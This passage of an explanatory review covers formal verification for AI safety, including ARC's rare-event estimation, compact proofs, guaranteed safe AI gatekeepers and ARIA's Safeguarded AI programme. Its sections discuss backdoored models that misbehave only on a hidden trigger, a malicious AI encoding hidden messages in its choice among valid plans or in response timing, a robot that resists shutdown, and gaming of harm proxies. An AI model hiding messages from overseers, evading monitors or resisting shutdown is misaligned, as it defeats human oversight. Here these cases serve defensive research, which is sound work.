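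Deeper networks are harder because the output of a ReLU no longer follows a bell curve. The researchers therefore carry summary numbers called cumulants from layer to layer. The first are averages and covariances, which measure how pairs of units vary together. With more computation, the researchers also include higher-order cumulants, which describe how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

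For networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that their method beats sampling for any fixed depth if the network is wide enough, though the proof assumes polynomial activation functions rather than ReLUs. This guarantee applies to the average error over random choices of weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network.

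The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, the method had an error below 30% for events a hundred times too rare for that many samples to detect. It beat every alternative the team tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times too rare. This is much better than the 2024 result, but the networks were untrained.

The method doesn't account for how training changes the weights. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, and they suspected that the estimates became less reliable once the weights were no longer random.

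Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny, fully trained networks that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters and a list of two numbers, the researchers calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000 in a few steps, where sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. For a network with 32 parameters and a list of three numbers, their method roughly matched sampling.

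ARC could not match sampling on a network with 432 parameters that takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Its researchers worked out what several of the 16 hidden units do. One, for instance, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. But most of the other units have too many connections to separate in this way, and the small errors in each approximation add up. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

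### What counts as explained

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi explained why he had become sceptical of the agenda by the time he left ARC in January 2025. His greatest worry was about facts that a network learns from its data. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack", but nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became famous. An explanation of the model therefore has to take some facts like this as given. But if it may also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it could miss the deception it was meant to reveal. Matolcsi did not see how to determine which facts an explanation should be allowed to take as given.

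He also worried that an automated search for explanations could waste effort. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing any link between the two. The search could then use up its compute rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the model involved in planning deception. He said ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and his own estimate was much lower.

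An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plans had become clearer. ARC now wants to explain everything the network computes and to assume only facts about where the data come from, preferring the simplest facts that suffice. One simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack", which takes up very few of a model's parameters. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would not assume it. The explanation would cover the whole model and be roughly as long as the model, so nobody would have to decide which behaviours to explain.

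This answers the objection in principle, but the researcher acknowledged that it makes the agenda look much more ambitious. ARC would still have to decide which facts about the data to include. Another ARC researcher had conceded in an earlier reply that no realistic use in alignment can avoid the question, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

Another objection, which the same researcher called one of the most serious, is that small estimates can get "lost in the noise". For the model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, any distribution that developers can write down will give those factors a minuscule probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to influence training.

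In his 2026 account of ARC's research, Michael Winer points out that Matolcsi's criticism came before much of the current agenda. But he acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem that requires identifying a network's structure and feeding it to an estimator. There may also be a barrier in principle, because most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no analysis of the finished network would help. ARC therefore plans to observe training and record each structure as it forms.

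The estimator still needs a specification, even though proof is no longer required. The plan is to use a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or their effects in the world, though this function may be far too slow for everyday use. Winer calls the choice of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

If a small network has a limited set of possible inputs, running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated how much shorter the proof can be if one understands how the network works. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 parameters, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right on an average of 99.92% of the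 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The networks all use much the same method. They give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a 50 gets tens of billions of times as much attention as a 30 in the same input, but only about 3.4 times as much as a 49. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

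This understanding shortens the proof. Because the network takes a weighted average of what it attends to, the hardest inputs are those with few distinct numbers. In the input 10, 20, 50, 30, for example, the last position has a special role because the network gives its answer there. The network must be right on this input if it is right on every input that ends in 30, contains 50, and fills the remaining places with 50, 30 and at most one of 10 and 20. The proof therefore has to consider sets of three numbers instead of four. It also reuses some intermediate results. In total, it takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and it still guarantees 95.3% accuracy.

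To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to avoid going through all the sets of three, so they considered parts of the network separately and assumed the worst about each. The table shows some of the 102 strategies they tried, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations, roughly | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Sets of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
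| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, with attention reduced to "larger numbers get more" and a limit on the error | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Pairs, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

The correction in the last row reduces the same kind of looseness that interval bounds showed in the earlier worked example. Suppose one part of a network contributes y and another contributes z − y, with y between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 1. The total is z, which is never below 0. Bounding the parts separately gives minimums of 0 and −10, which add up to a lower bound of −10. The correction moves the average effect of y from the second part to the first, where it cancels, and the bound returns to 0. Without the correction, the guaranteed accuracy falls by half.

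These are real proofs that don't assume independence, but they cover only a share of inputs. At 95.3%, almost 800,000 inputs remain unproved, although the network gets most of them right. That may be enough to support a claim about competence, but not a claim that a model never does something catastrophic, because it could do so on one of the unproved inputs.

### Errors with no pattern

In the shorter proofs, most of the lost accuracy comes from parts of the network that nobody could explain. The table of how much attention each number gives to every other is very nearly a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But calculating the table exactly requires multiplying several large matrices, which the shortest proofs need to avoid.

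Gross and colleagues tried approximating each matrix separately. The individual errors were small, but the proof had to assume that they combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. For example, a thousand errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, usually add up to about 0.3 in one direction or the other, but a proof that can't establish anything about their signs has to allow for a total of 10.

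The problem is likely to be worse in larger networks, where errors pass through more layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors cancel out. They suggest giving up on a worst-case bound here and accepting the kind of typical-case estimate that ARC wants, which would assume the errors are independent and give 0.3. Using that estimate would be reasonable for accidental errors, but much less safe if the weights came from a process that selected for networks that look good under it.

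Compact proofs may be more useful for judging explanations than for certifying models. Interpretability researchers have few objective ways to tell whether they have understood a network. In the experiments, the closer a network's attention was to the single pattern, the better the bound tended to be, even for proofs of the same length. A bad explanation therefore produces a loose bound or a long proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test for explanations that researchers have found by other means, and cites two later papers that developed it. Gross and colleagues admitted that their own proofs had not led to any new kind of insight into the networks.

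An ordinary verifier can also check an explanation. Researchers often claim that a small part of a network, called a circuit, is responsible for some behaviour, and they test the claim by disabling everything else and running the network on examples. If the network is small enough, they could instead have a verifier prove that the circuit and the full network give the same answer on every input in some region. The proof would not show whether the behaviour itself is safe.

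## Guaranteed safe AI and proof relative to a world model, 2023–2025

Whether a behaviour is safe usually depends on its consequences. The ACAS Xu proofs covered the networks' advice, but not whether an aircraft following it would avoid the other aircraft. In 2023 and 2024, two overlapping groups of researchers proposed proofs that would also cover the consequences. They also wanted to stop trying to verify large networks directly.

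In their 2023 manifesto, *Provably safe systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people should let powerful AI systems act only if a mathematical proof shows that the action meets safety requirements written by humans.

### No proof, no action

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provably compliant system" for any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. One kind is proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a proof of what it will and won't do. Compliant hardware would check the proof and run the program only if the proof is valid. A "provable contract" would extend the check to physical actions, using secure hardware to test a proposed action against a formal rule before a device carries it out.

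In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Under their proposal, the design program, the processors it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any of these points.

The scheme relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. A checker for Metamath, a formal system that can express nearly all of mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. A proof checker can be far simpler than whatever wrote the proof, whereas Christiano's overseer had to be considerably smarter than the model it judged. An AI can write both the program and the proof without anyone having to trust it, because a sound checker won't accept a proof of a false statement, however intelligent the AI is.

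Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that this is the only path to controllable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. Because a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and that a powerful hostile AI may well find it.

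For a fully described finite machine, the first step is right, because a list of every state, each marked as checked, would count as a proof. But such a proof can be far too long to write down, so developers who have failed to find one don't know whether the system has a flaw or is safe but too complex to prove so in practice. The attacker's computing power is also limited. The argument gives a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that every system without one will fail.

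### World model, specification and verifier

The following year a group of 17 researchers described a broader family of approaches. It included Tegmark, Omohundro and Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
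- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence that anyone can audit, such as a proof or a bound on the probability of harm, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

An AI might control a driverless cart in a warehouse corridor that ends at a wall, choosing the cart's speed once a second. The world model could consist of two rules. Each second the cart moves forward by its current speed, and braking reduces that speed by 1 metre per second at the start of each second. The specification is that the cart never reaches the wall. The verifier has to show that no sequence of events allowed by the two rules ends in a collision.

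An ordinary network verifier could prove that the AI never orders a speed above 5 metres per second. That property concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, so proving it doesn't show whether the cart will hit the wall, which also depends on the brakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a chatbot to show how much can depend on the outside world. Suppose developers want to ensure that it never gives harmful advice. A user asks for the quickest way home, and the chatbot recommends the river bridge. That is good advice on Monday but dangerous on Tuesday, after a flood has damaged the bridge. Because the question and the reply are the same on both days, a specification that covers only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two cases. The specification has to refer to the state of the bridge, and checking it requires information about that state.

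A specification could instead forbid the chatbot from giving advice that it believes to be harmful. This avoids the need to model bridges but requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. Using a measurable proxy for harm is also risky. For example, a system could meet a limit on user-reported injuries by discouraging reports.

The chatbot example is a strong argument for a world model, but nobody knows how to build one for a chatbot. Ammann, one of the 17 authors, defends the programme in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) but concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain. Ammann expects it to work where the science is solid and the dynamics aren't chaotic, as in managing electricity grids or supply chains.

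In a comment on Ammann's essay defending the approach, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, complained that advocates restrict it to closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but appeal to the dangers of current and near-future AI when they argue for its importance. Ammann's answer in the essay is that many narrow applications would add up, especially if they secured the infrastructure that a rogue AI or a terrorist would attack. That would reduce the damage an uncontrolled AI could do, but it wouldn't make a general-purpose assistant safe.

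### Eleven levels of verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee they would give.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Test templates filled in at random to cover more cases |
| 4 | An automated search for failures that adapts to the system's responses |
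| 5 | A similar search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | A search that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | The same, but starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on how much is still uncovered at any time |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

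"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need verification at Level 8, 9 or 10. Up to Level 5, a search that finds no failures leaves an unknown number of inputs unexplored. Levels 6 and 7 add a guarantee that holds only in the limit of infinite time, so a search stopped after a week may have covered nearly everything or almost nothing. From Level 8 on, the developer can stop at a particular time and state what the evidence rules out.

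Level 8 is much weaker than Level 9. A tool that has checked 99.9% of all possible situations leaves 0.1% unchecked, and one unchecked situation is enough for a deceptive model to misbehave. The unchecked share limits the probability of failure only if someone also knows how likely those situations are. Level 10 matters less for formal proofs, since a small trusted program can check a proof that no human could follow. The paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser than its advice about levels, because the definition also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit.

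The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, Level 3 is a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model and instead requires safety in every possible world.

Specification levels run from 0 to 7. At Level 2, an opaque AI system interprets rules written in ordinary language, much as Hubinger's overseer would. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties, and Level 4 combines logical formulas with learned networks, like Xie and colleagues' rule about stop signs. A Level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context.

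If we ignore rounding errors, the ACAS Xu proofs had a Level 9 verifier and a Level 3 specification, but no world model. A system can therefore have an excellent verifier and still be far from meeting the programme's requirements.

### Checking plans instead of the planner

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but answers that the programme aims to prove things about the world model, not about the large model, which only supplies proposals.

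A device that Omohundro calls a gatekeeper stands between the AI and the world. The AI submits a plan together with a proof that the plan meets the specification, and the gatekeeper lets the plan through only if the proof is valid. Write s for the current situation, y for the plan, and W(s, y) for the set of outcomes that the world model allows if the plan goes ahead. The claim to check is

w is acceptable for every w in W(s, y)

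Here "every" covers the ways the world might respond to one particular plan, not the inputs a network might receive. The claim doesn't involve the network's weights, so the network's size no longer affects how hard the claim is to prove.

Requiring a proof of safety with each proposal also handles a case that adversarial training could not, in which a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Nobody has to find the trigger in advance. If the model later sees the factors and proposes something harmful, there can be no valid proof that the proposal is safe, as long as the world model and the specification capture the harm.

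A gatekeeper can't force the AI to propose anything useful, and refusing every plan isn't always safe. A self-driving car, for example, can't safely switch off its controller on a motorway. Ammann describes a design called black-box simplex that adds a simple backup controller. The gatekeeper then only has to prove that, after the next step or two, the backup could still bring the system to safety, rather than prove that the AI will behave safely forever.

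The cart's backup is to brake until it stops. If it starts braking at 5 metres per second, it travels 4 metres in the first second, then 3, 2 and 1, or 10 metres in total. Suppose the wall is 22 metres away and the AI outputs a target speed of 5 metres per second every time.

1. The first step would leave 17 metres, so the gatekeeper allows it.
2. The second would leave 12 metres, so the gatekeeper allows that too.
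3. The third would leave 7 metres, which is less than the 10 the brakes need. The gatekeeper refuses, and the backup stops the cart 2 metres from the wall.

The gatekeeper never had to predict the AI's later requests. The AI could be a network of any size, and it could be malicious.

A malicious AI might still do harm through a plan that meets the specification. If many plans do, it can use its choice among them to send a hidden message. An engineering design with 300 parts that each work equally well in two orientations can carry 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then either give the one correct answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical design problems have a single correct answer, so this would exclude a lot of useful work. Ammann accepts that users could settle for limiting how much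 information the choice carries. One commenter pointed out that the AI might still send information through the time it takes to answer.

### A network reduced to one assumption

In some systems, the proof must account for a neural network. The cart may rely on a camera and a network that estimates the distance to the wall, and nobody can write down what it means to recognise a wall from pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying safety for the system as a whole. For a self-driving car, "no collision" is much easier to define than "correct object detection".

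The proof then replaces the network with a simpler description, called an abstraction. For the cart, it could replace the millions of weights in the camera's network with the single claim that the estimated distance is never wrong by more than 1 metre. The gatekeeper subtracts 1 metre from each estimate and otherwise works as before.

Someone still has to justify that number. A network verifier might be able to, but it would need a description of every picture the camera might take, and the benchmarks with generated images only partly solved that problem. Testing gives an average, which can become irrelevant when there is dust on the lens. A laser rangefinder could check the estimates while the cart runs and trigger the brakes if its readings disagree with them. This is probably the most practical answer, although it relies on the laser.

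### Turning a network into code

Tegmark and Omohundro made the more radical proposal of using the network for learning and then discarding it. They argue that the strength of neural networks is how easily they learn, and that ordinary programs can run just as fast once someone knows the algorithm. AI could write the program directly or extract it from a trained network. Developers would then verify and deploy the program.

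Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction for very simple tasks. Their method, MIPS, uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. The hidden state is a list of numbers that serves as the network's memory. For a network that adds two binary numbers, MIPS works roughly as follows:

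1. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.
3. It records the hidden states on many examples. For addition, they fall into four tight clusters, which stand for two bits: the digit to output and the digit to carry.
4. It tabulates how the bits change at each step and looks for the shortest formula that fits the table. The new carry, for instance, is 1 if at least two of the old carry and the two input digits are 1.
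5. It puts the formulas into a short Python program.

Other networks store whole numbers instead of bits. If the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS reads the states as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described how his team next translated the addition program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including numbers far outside the training data. The proof is a worst-case guarantee for numbers of any length, whereas the networks in the annual competition take inputs of a fixed size. The proof would have failed if the extraction had garbled the algorithm, so nobody needs to trust the extraction either.

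MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when asked to write a program from examples, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. But Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so MIPS failed on nearly half of the tasks that the networks had learned. The method as described also scales badly, because it tries every possible assignment of bits to clusters. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four.

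A more serious doubt is whether most of a large network's knowledge can be expressed compactly. Addition has a short algorithm and an exact specification, but a language model also stores a vast number of separate facts that follow no rule, and a program containing them all might be as hard to understand as the network. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and he expects that someone will still have to handle the risks of whatever software can't replace. Tegmark (2025) conjectured in *Provably Safe AI* that the extractable share of a network's knowledge grows with the network's intelligence. If so, stronger systems would be easier to replace with code, but a method's success on 32 small tasks is little evidence for the conjecture.

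### When the world model is wrong

A proof relative to a world model is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, given that it has been right so far. If a plan is provably safe in the model for n steps, then in reality it is safe with probability at least

(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this comes to about 37%. A controller that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. To keep the guarantee at 99% over those 10,000 steps, e would have to be about one in a million.

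The 37% is a lower limit, since a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to harm. Proving safety over shorter periods doesn't raise this limit by itself. The guarantee for 100 steps is 99%, but over a hundred such periods in a row it falls back to 37%. Short periods help if the system uses each break to measure what has happened and correct its course.

The formula can also be too optimistic about the plans an AI chooses. Suppose the world model is wrong about one plan in 10,000, and its errors make those plans look unusually fast. If an AI compares a million plans and submits the fastest one that passes, about a hundred of the million will look faster than they are, and the AI will probably submit one of those. A small average error doesn't protect against this kind of selection, and the same is true of a learned judge.

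Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes the more general objection that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. He gives the example of the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's code wouldn't make its software fail, but they had no proof about the descent through the atmosphere or about a faulty transistor. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

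Ammann agrees that the guarantee concerns a model, but replies that a model can be right without being precise. A sound overapproximation includes everything that can happen and some things that can't. This applies the idea behind relaxations in network verification to the world.

The cart's original model fails on a wet floor. If the brakes take only half a metre per second off the speed each second, a cart moving at 5 metres per second needs 22.5 metres to stop instead of 10, and it hits the wall. In a more cautious model, the brakes would take off at least half a metre per second each second. Proofs in that model cover dry floors, wet floors and any mixture, so nobody has to measure how wet the floor is. This also answers Dickson's point that a prediction needs complete data about the starting conditions, which he illustrates with a brain map that took years of work and covered a millionth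 of a human brain.

This caution means the cart has to slow down much earlier, even on dry floors. If the model also allows a person to step out anywhere at any moment, the only plan that passes may be to stand still. The model is also sound only if the warehouse floor is never icy, which no proof can establish.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to the backup when they disagree. Hatfield-Dodds objected that monitoring would be pointless if anyone believed in the guarantee. That seems too strong, because the proof holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. But the monitor helps only if the backup doesn't rely on the same wrong assumption. On an icy floor, it would detect that the cart wasn't slowing as predicted, but switching to the backup wouldn't help because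 the brakes would already be on.

Ammann's example of a good simplification comes from a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot played well enough to beat most people. But the simulation had no proven limit on its error, so the example is evidence that simplified models can be useful, not that they can be sound.

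### The argument over DNA

The sharpest disagreement was about machines that make DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested verifying that the risk from a given sequence stays below a conservative bound. Dickson argued that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation modeled a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds objected similarly to Tegmark and Omohundro's paper. He read it as requiring DNA machines to prove that their products are safe for humans, which he said would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

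Ammann answered that a full simulation is necessary only for a precise prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and prove that no pair lets the virus in. Because this check overapproximates the risk, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It is much easier than simulating a body, though still beyond current methods. But it would show only that a sequence can't enter cells by that route, and Dickson had noted that a sequence might also do harm if someone inserted it directly into human DNA.

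Omohundro took a different position in a comment on Ammann's essay, saying that he and Tegmark had never meant machines to work out which sequences are safe. Instead, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else, which is a property engineers could plausibly verify. The board would have to decide which sequences are safe without a proof.

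Both replies make the problem tractable by proving something narrower. A reader of Dickson's essay accused him of attacking a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also mention the modest goal of synthesisers that can't make certain known pathogens. The same reader found Dickson's criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims fairly reasonable.

Dickson had also written that advocates expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can refer to probabilities, so a proof could establish, for example, that the chance of an accident is below one in a million. The reply describes the 2024 paper correctly, but it doesn't help much with Dickson's main worry, because a proved bound on a probability depends on the world model as much as a proof of impossibility does.

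### What faster theorem provers can't settle

Both sides expected AI to get better at proving theorems, and it did. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof by its AI that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Dickson had argued that the bottleneck lies earlier, in modelling and specification, where experts have already spent millions of hours. He thought only a superintelligent AI would make a decisive difference there, and that it would come too late to help. Ammann expected AI assistants to draft world models and point out surprising consequences, while human experts checked every part.

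Progress in theorem proving doesn't settle the disagreement about world models. A checker can grade each attempted proof immediately, so an AI can practise on millions of them. No program can grade a model of a power grid this way, because the only test is whether the grid behaves as predicted, and measurements are scarcest for the rare events that matter most.

Someone also has to establish that the machine in use is the one described in the proof. Dickson pointed out that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether a proof they have received applies to the system they are talking to. Ammann proposes tying proofs to particular devices with cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant chips. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with the hardware. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical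 weaknesses in the hardware. A signature shows that a chip holds a certain key, but people still have to trust whoever made the chip.

In his comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several projects had only just received funding, including some from ARIA. ARIA is a British research agency where Dalrymple ran a programme on the idea.

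### Complexity eased, specification moved

The design helps more with complexity than with the other problem Christiano named in 2018. Proofs no longer have to follow a computation through billions of weights, and the untrusted AI can find them. Some of the difficulty returns if the world model is detailed, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect models derived from basic physics to require immense computation. But they argue that an environment is often simpler than a skilled way of acting in it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, while a strong chess program may need a large network. Chess is a favourable case because people invented the rules and know them exactly.

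Guaranteed safe AI mostly moves the specification problem from outputs to outcomes. It needs a formal statement of which outcomes are catastrophic, where Christiano needed one for outputs, and it also needs a model of how outputs lead to outcomes, so there is more to write down. This is still an improvement where engineers already have a good model, because they can write "no power line carries more than its rated current" but could never list a neural network's acceptable outputs. They can also reuse the model and specification for the next AI system, whereas a proof about one network's weights no longer applies once the weights change.

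Even some malign failures become easy to state. Christiano's example was a household robot that locks its owner out of the control panel. A specification could require that the stop button always cuts the power within a second, and a model of the wiring would be enough to prove it, without any definition of malign behaviour. The proof wouldn't rule out the robot persuading its owner not to press the button, because ruling that out would require a model of the owner.

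## From verifying AI to verifying what AI builds, 2025–2026

Dalrymple set out to build a working gatekeeper through the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA. By May 2026 the programme had dropped its machine-learning strand and shifted its focus from gatekeepers to proofs about the software, hardware and controllers that AI systems produce. AI was by then making such proofs much easier to write.

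### The gatekeeper programme

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) set out a four-year programme with £59 million in funding. Researchers would use advanced AI to build a gatekeeper for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. The gatekeeper would keep other AI systems within agreed limits as they did that job. Dalrymple wanted the kind of assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Even small improvements in jobs like grid balancing, which cost Britain £7 billion in 2022/3, are worth a lot of money.

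The plan had three strands. The first would produce the languages and tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. In the second, teams would train AI systems to use those tools, and in the third, engineers would apply the results. Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration of a gatekeeper on a real grid would make it easier for people to agree that powerful AI should operate only behind one.

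### Two changes of plan

In November 2025, ARIA was about to choose teams for the main phase of the machine-learning strand. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay a team to develop, and that he would more likely than not fund none of the applicants. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and they did.

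Dalrymple also wanted results sooner because he now expected AI to change society sooner. This was a reason to choose computer security, where people find out quickly whether something works. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, and AI is making sophisticated online attacks possible for more people.

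Nora Ammann, who had defended guaranteed safe AI against its critics, took over as director. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she moved the £18 million once meant for machine learning into tooling. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. Cybersecurity became the first application because the need was urgent and because formally verified components in an earlier American programme had withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

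Dalrymple's forecast about general-purpose models has held up well, since these models were writing very large proofs within a year. Giving up on early agreement about gatekeepers matters more for alignment, because a gatekeeper would have screened everything a powerful AI might do. A verified firewall protects a power station from one kind of attack, whoever the attacker is, but doesn't restrict what else the AI can try.

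### Artefacts that come with proofs

Ammann's case for the new target begins with the fact that AI can write code faster than people can review it. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. She wants AI agents to deliver a proof along with whatever they make, whether a program, a chip design or a machine controller. A small trusted checker would then check the proof, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme for proof-carrying code.

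The toolkit applies the gatekeeper's rule on a smaller scale. Ammann describes a database that can reject new entries without a valid proof, so many agents can build on each other's results without trusting each other.

### What a proof costs now

The usual example of how much work verification used to take is seL4, a kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, count 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly in the kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C.

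Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6 OS kernel*, did something comparable in 102 days, which is at most a little over half a person-year, even if both worked every day. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of code. AI agents wrote most of the 1.6-million-line proof, which has about 240 lines for every line of code. The researchers designed the overall method and wrote instructions for the agents that were about three times as long as their paper. A program checked the proofs, so the researchers didn't have to read them.

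The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. The xv6 proof goes down to individual machine instructions and covers several processor cores running at once, but it doesn't show that one program can't leak data to another, as proofs for seL4 do. Proving this is still slow. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, didn't finish this part for one family of processors until August 2026, more than two years after proving that the kernel's code works correctly on them.

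Much larger projects followed in the autumn. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, produced with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026). While working on them, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) described how Google DeepMind's agents had proved security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal.

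| Software | Who wrote the proof | Lines of proof | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | People | 200,000 | The C code meets the kernel's specification |
| xv6 kernel | AI agents, directed by two researchers | 1.6 million | The kernel stays safe, and certain typed commands give only the right output |
| Signal, one-to-one messaging | AI agents, with specifications that people guided and approved | 6.5 million | Secrecy and authentication, down to machine code |
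| 123 open-source libraries | Claude | 180 million | Security properties of the compiled code |

Some of the people behind these projects previously worked on verifying neural networks. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's network verification group in 2019, co-wrote the Signal paper and announced the result in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026). Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had worked on compact proofs for tiny transformers, contributed to Anthropic's project. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation has also planned to verify Signal.

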